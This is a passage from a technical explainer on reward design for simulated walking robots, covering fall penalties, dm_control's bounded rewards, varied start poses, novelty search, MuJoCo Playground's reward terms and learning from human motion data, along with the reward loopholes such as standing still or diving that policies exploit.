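Algorithms that maximise the average reward per step need a different way to discourage falls. The researcher stands the robot up again after each fall and deducts a fixed cost, c. A robot that stands still averages b points a step, where b is the survival bonus. One that earns a forward reward of f and falls every K steps averages

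b + f − c/K

Moving earns a higher return than standing if the robot stays up for more than c/f steps between falls, where c is the penalty for a fall and f is the forward reward per step. The survival bonus cancels out because a moving robot and a standing one both collect it on every step. At 1 metre per second, Humanoid earns a forward reward of 1.25 per step, so it has to stay up for more than 80 steps between falls if the penalty is 100, and more than 8 if it is 10.

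If the reset penalty is low, a robot can earn more by diving over and over than by walking steadily. The stumbling robot in the earlier example earns 3 points a step for 30 steps and then falls. With a survival bonus of 1 point a step and a reset penalty of 10, it averages 3.67 points a step, compared with 1.5 for the slow walker. The slow walker earns more only if the penalty exceeds 75. With a penalty that high, a learner moving at 0.5 metres per second must last more than 150 steps between falls to do better than standing still.

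The right penalty therefore depends on how far the robot can lunge and how easily it falls. Hisaki and Ono found that a penalty of 10 points worked best for Ant, but that may be too low for Hopper.

### Rewards between 0 and 1

In *dm_control*, Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues (2020) describe DeepMind's Control Suite, a separate set of MuJoCo tasks. Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, with one exception outside the benchmark set. Falls don't end an episode, and every episode lasts 1,000 steps. All learning curves therefore fit on an axis from 0 to 1,000, and researchers can average scores across tasks. Tassa and colleagues add that a score below 800 is certainly suboptimal, a reference point that the Gymnasium tasks lack.

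The suite's version of HalfCheetah has the simplest running reward:

reward = max(0, min(forward speed / 10, 1))

A cheetah earns nothing for standing still and the maximum reward for running at 10 metres per second. Because the formula doesn't include posture, a cheetah that slides along on its back at 2 metres per second earns 200 points an episode.

The walker's reward does include posture. The suite's code for the walking task combines posture and speed like this:

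reward = posture × (1 + 5m)/6

Here m is the forward speed in metres per second, limited to between 0 and 1. The posture score also runs from 0 to 1. Torso height counts for three-quarters of it and being upright for one-quarter.

A walker that stands perfectly but does not walk earns one-sixth of a point per step, or about 167 points an episode. That is far enough below 800 that it should not be mistaken for a good walker. In Gymnasium's Humanoid, by contrast, a robot that stands still scores nearly as much as TD3 does on average.

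The formula also gives a proportionally larger reward increase for a first shuffle. Moving at 0.1 metres per second raises the walker's reward by half, from 0.17 to 0.25, whereas in Gymnasium it raises Hopper's reward by a tenth, from 1 to 1.1. The advantage largely disappears in the walker's running task, where the target speed is 8 metres per second and the same shuffle adds only 0.01.

Because the formula multiplies posture by speed, a robot that dives forward soon loses most of its reward. But many odd gaits remain possible. Tassa and colleagues note that the suite's humanoid can solve its tasks by running backwards or sideways. They consider this variety useful for studying local optima.

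The team also tested every task for loopholes by running several learning algorithms on it. They revised each task until its physics was stable and at least one algorithm solved it correctly, and they put tasks that no algorithm had solved into a separate set. The software can colour a robot according to its reward, so a person watching a replay can see which movements earn reward.

Bounded rewards don't remove the discounting problem. The suite's notional goal is the long-run average reward, but Tassa and colleagues say their algorithms still use a discounted sum.

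### Starting from more poses

Reda and colleagues, who used varied starting poses to get a walker past standing still, also measured how such poses affect returns.

The standard tasks draw each joint's starting angle from within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of zero. For the wider starts, the range is a fraction κ of the joint's full range. The table compares policies trained on wide starts with policies trained only on the standard ones.

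| Robot | κ | Standard training, standard test | Wide training, wide test | Standard training, wide test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1 | 3,422 | 3,139 | 1,647 |
| HalfCheetah | 1 | 2,808 | 2,002 | 2,118 |
| Hopper | 0.3 | 2,300 | 1,358 | 761 |
| Walker2D | 0.3 | 2,459 | 2,359 | 644 |
| Walker2D | 0.5 | 2,459 | 1,793 | 199 |

At κ = 0.3, a Walker2D policy trained and tested on wide starts lost only 4 per cent of its return. A policy trained on standard starts lost 74 per cent in the same test, so its high benchmark score depended on starting in a familiar pose.

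Reda and colleagues conclude that wide starts slow learning but produce more robust policies. HalfCheetah is an exception, since the policy from standard training did slightly better even on wide starts. Lower returns don't always reflect worse learning, because some starting poses may make a fall almost unavoidable. The paper lists identical Hopper returns, to two decimal places, for κ = 0.5 and κ = 1, which is probably a copying mistake.

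Starting episodes from varied states mainly helps learners stuck in local optima and exposes policies that work only in familiar poses. It doesn't change the reward for each gait, so a robust robot may still hop on one leg.

### Strong motors first, weaker ones later

Strong motors make learning easier but lead to unnatural gaits. Reda and colleagues suggest, but did not test, starting with high torque limits and lowering them during training, so that the robot could find a working gait while it is strong and adapt it as its motors weaken.

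*MuJoCo Playground* (Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues, 2025), which describes the simulation suite of the same name, reports a closely related case. The team trained handstand policies for the four-legged Unitree Go1 and ended an episode whenever the robot exceeded a power limit. They gradually lowered this limit from 400 to 200 watts. The policies then worked on the real robot without further training.

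This is encouraging, but the robot was balancing on two legs, and the team didn't report a run with the lower limit from the start. They also added penalties for energy use and joint acceleration, so lowering the limit may not be the only cause of the result. For walking, lowering the limit too early could push the robot back into standing, which takes little power.

### Looking for different behaviour

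Rewarding novelty may help a learner that keeps finding the same poor policy. In 2017, Edoardo Conti and colleagues added a novelty reward to evolution strategies, measuring novelty by where the robot finished. In one test, a Humanoid rewarded for moving forward faced a three-sided enclosure. Ordinary evolution strategies led the robot into the enclosure, where it got stuck, while versions that rewarded new finishing places found a way around.

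Finishing position is a good measure for detecting standing policies because they all finish in the same place. Once the search has found one, the others earn almost no novelty reward.

Rewarding novelty can also distract from the task. Sun, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Novel Policy Seeking with Constrained Optimization*, therefore required a minimum amount of novelty instead of rewarding it. They trained ten ordinary PPO policies with different seeds, then ten more that had to differ from all the earlier ones. During training, the algorithm compared the actions that the new policy and each earlier one chose from the same sensor readings. The episode ended if the running average of the new policy's difference from the closest earlier policy fell below a threshold. The rule could ignore the first few steps, when all policies tend to act alike.

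| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with different seeds | 1,292 | 2,196 | 1,127 |
| PPO with a novelty reward | 1,253 | 1,992 | 1,091 |
| PPO with a minimum novelty | 2,536 | 2,282 | 1,875 |

Hopper's average return nearly doubled. Sun and colleagues explain that ordinary PPO policies tended to jump as far as possible and then end the episode. If a new policy copied this jump, its episode would be cut short, so the algorithm had to find another way to earn reward. Walker2d's average return rose only 4 per cent, much less than the spread between its runs. The ordinary novelty reward lowered the average return on all three robots.

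The Hopper result is good evidence that novelty can help a learner escape a local optimum, but the paper doesn't report distance or episode length for the new policies. A return of 2,536 could come from a Hopper that travels at 1.5 metres per second for the whole episode or from a faster one that falls. The method also compares actions, so it could count two policies as different when they use different torques to produce almost the same gait.

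This requires considerable extra training, because the researcher must first train a set of policies to avoid. The threshold must also be chosen carefully. Sun and colleagues set it to the average difference between their PPO policies, and found that returns fell when they raised it too far.

### Sixteen terms for a usable gait

Researchers who want a policy to work on a real robot usually describe the gait in much more detail. Zakka and colleagues list sixteen reward terms for locomotion in MuJoCo Playground, compared with at most four in the Gymnasium tasks. In most of these tasks, the robot has to match a commanded velocity, and the main term is

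k × exp(−(distance between commanded and actual velocity)² / σ)

The constant k sets the size of the reward, and σ sets how quickly it shrinks as the error grows. Other terms concern the height, timing and slip of the feet, posture, torque, energy use and sudden changes in action. For humanoids, a clock sets when each foot should be in the air. Reda and colleagues found that adding a clock only to the policy's inputs sped up learning for Hopper but didn't raise its final return. In Playground, the clock also affects the reward, so it can change which gait scores best.

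These terms penalise movements such as dragging a foot or waving the arms, which the older tasks score almost the same as good walking. But many of them also favour standing still. The next table applies the printed formulas to a robot that should be walking straight ahead but is standing in its default pose.

| Reward terms | Effect on a standing robot |
|---|---|
| Turning speed | Full reward, because it isn't turning |
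| Forward and sideways speed | Partial reward, higher for slow commands |
| Foot timing | Full reward whenever a foot should be on the ground |
| Time feet spend in the air | No reward |
| Orientation, joint position, overall pose | Little or no loss |
| Foot slip, foot clearance, changes in action, energy, vertical speed, rolling and pitching | No penalty |
| Torque | Small penalty for holding up its weight |
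| Falling | No penalty |
| "Stand still" | Same for every policy |

The printed formula for the last term contains only the commanded speed, so nothing the robot does can change the term, even though it sounds like the remedy. It is probably meant to fix the opposite problem, a robot that keeps stepping when it should stop.

A standing robot can earn much of the main reward for speed if the commanded speed is low. With σ = 0.25, a value chosen for illustration, it receives 78 per cent of that reward when the command is 0.25 metres per second, 37 per cent at 0.5 and 2 per cent at 1. Commanding higher speeds therefore makes standing much less rewarding. Marching on the spot may be another loophole, because it also earns the rewards for foot timing and air time.

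Adding reward terms therefore creates new ways to score without walking. Whether a policy learns one of them depends on the weights and the training. Playground's policies did learn to walk, and Zakka and colleagues ran them on the Go1 and three real humanoids. But the policy in *Light-Loco-Parkour* that stopped in front of obstacles shows that the problem still occurs in newer tasks.

Playground also raises any negative total reward to zero. A robot then can't gain by falling early to escape penalties, which Schulman and colleagues' constant was also meant to prevent. But a clumsy gait and a slightly less clumsy one both earn zero if their penalties outweigh their rewards, so the algorithm gets no signal that one is better.

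Letting a language model write the reward doesn't avoid these problems, as Fu and colleagues' leg-swinging Humanoid showed.

Zakka and colleagues respond by speeding up trial and error. They write that the behaviour that earns reward is "often irregular in unexpected ways", so people have to watch the robot, adjust the reward and train again. The Go1's first walking policy on flat ground trained in under five minutes on two graphics cards, and the humanoids' first policies trained in under half an hour. At that speed, a researcher can test several rewards in an afternoon.

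### Showing the robot how people walk

A reward with many terms can still leave out much of what makes a gait look natural. *HuMBLE* compares a humanoid policy that learned partly from recordings of human movement with one trained only on hand-written rewards. The second policy's reward had more than a dozen terms for the gait alone, covering the angle, height, sliding and jerk of the feet, the posture of the torso, and the position and torque of the joints.

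Both policies followed commands about equally well and withstood similar pushes. The policy trained without human recordings usually reached high speeds sooner. But on the Boston Dynamics Atlas R1, it coordinated its arms and legs less well and lacked the other policy's straight knee and heel-to-toe roll. These differences in gait were judged by eye. The paper measured how closely the recording-based policy matched human movement, but not how closely the other one did.

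The policy that used the recordings also followed commands more accurately at very low speeds. *HuMBLE* attributes this to examples of slow, shuffling steps, which are hard to discover from the reward alone. A standing Hopper also fails to discover shuffling, so demonstrations may help when a learner is stuck as well as when the reward is incomplete.

The method needs about three hours of motion capture, and the team had to record more whenever a movement such as sidestepping turned out badly. It made its largest errors on commands that the recordings barely covered, such as fast diagonal walking.

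Even with human examples, the policy for the Unitree G1 learned to keep the robot's ankles stiff. This caused no trouble on the simulator's flat floor, but the real robot often stumbled when its foot landed at an unusual angle. The team fixed this by adding uneven ground to the training.
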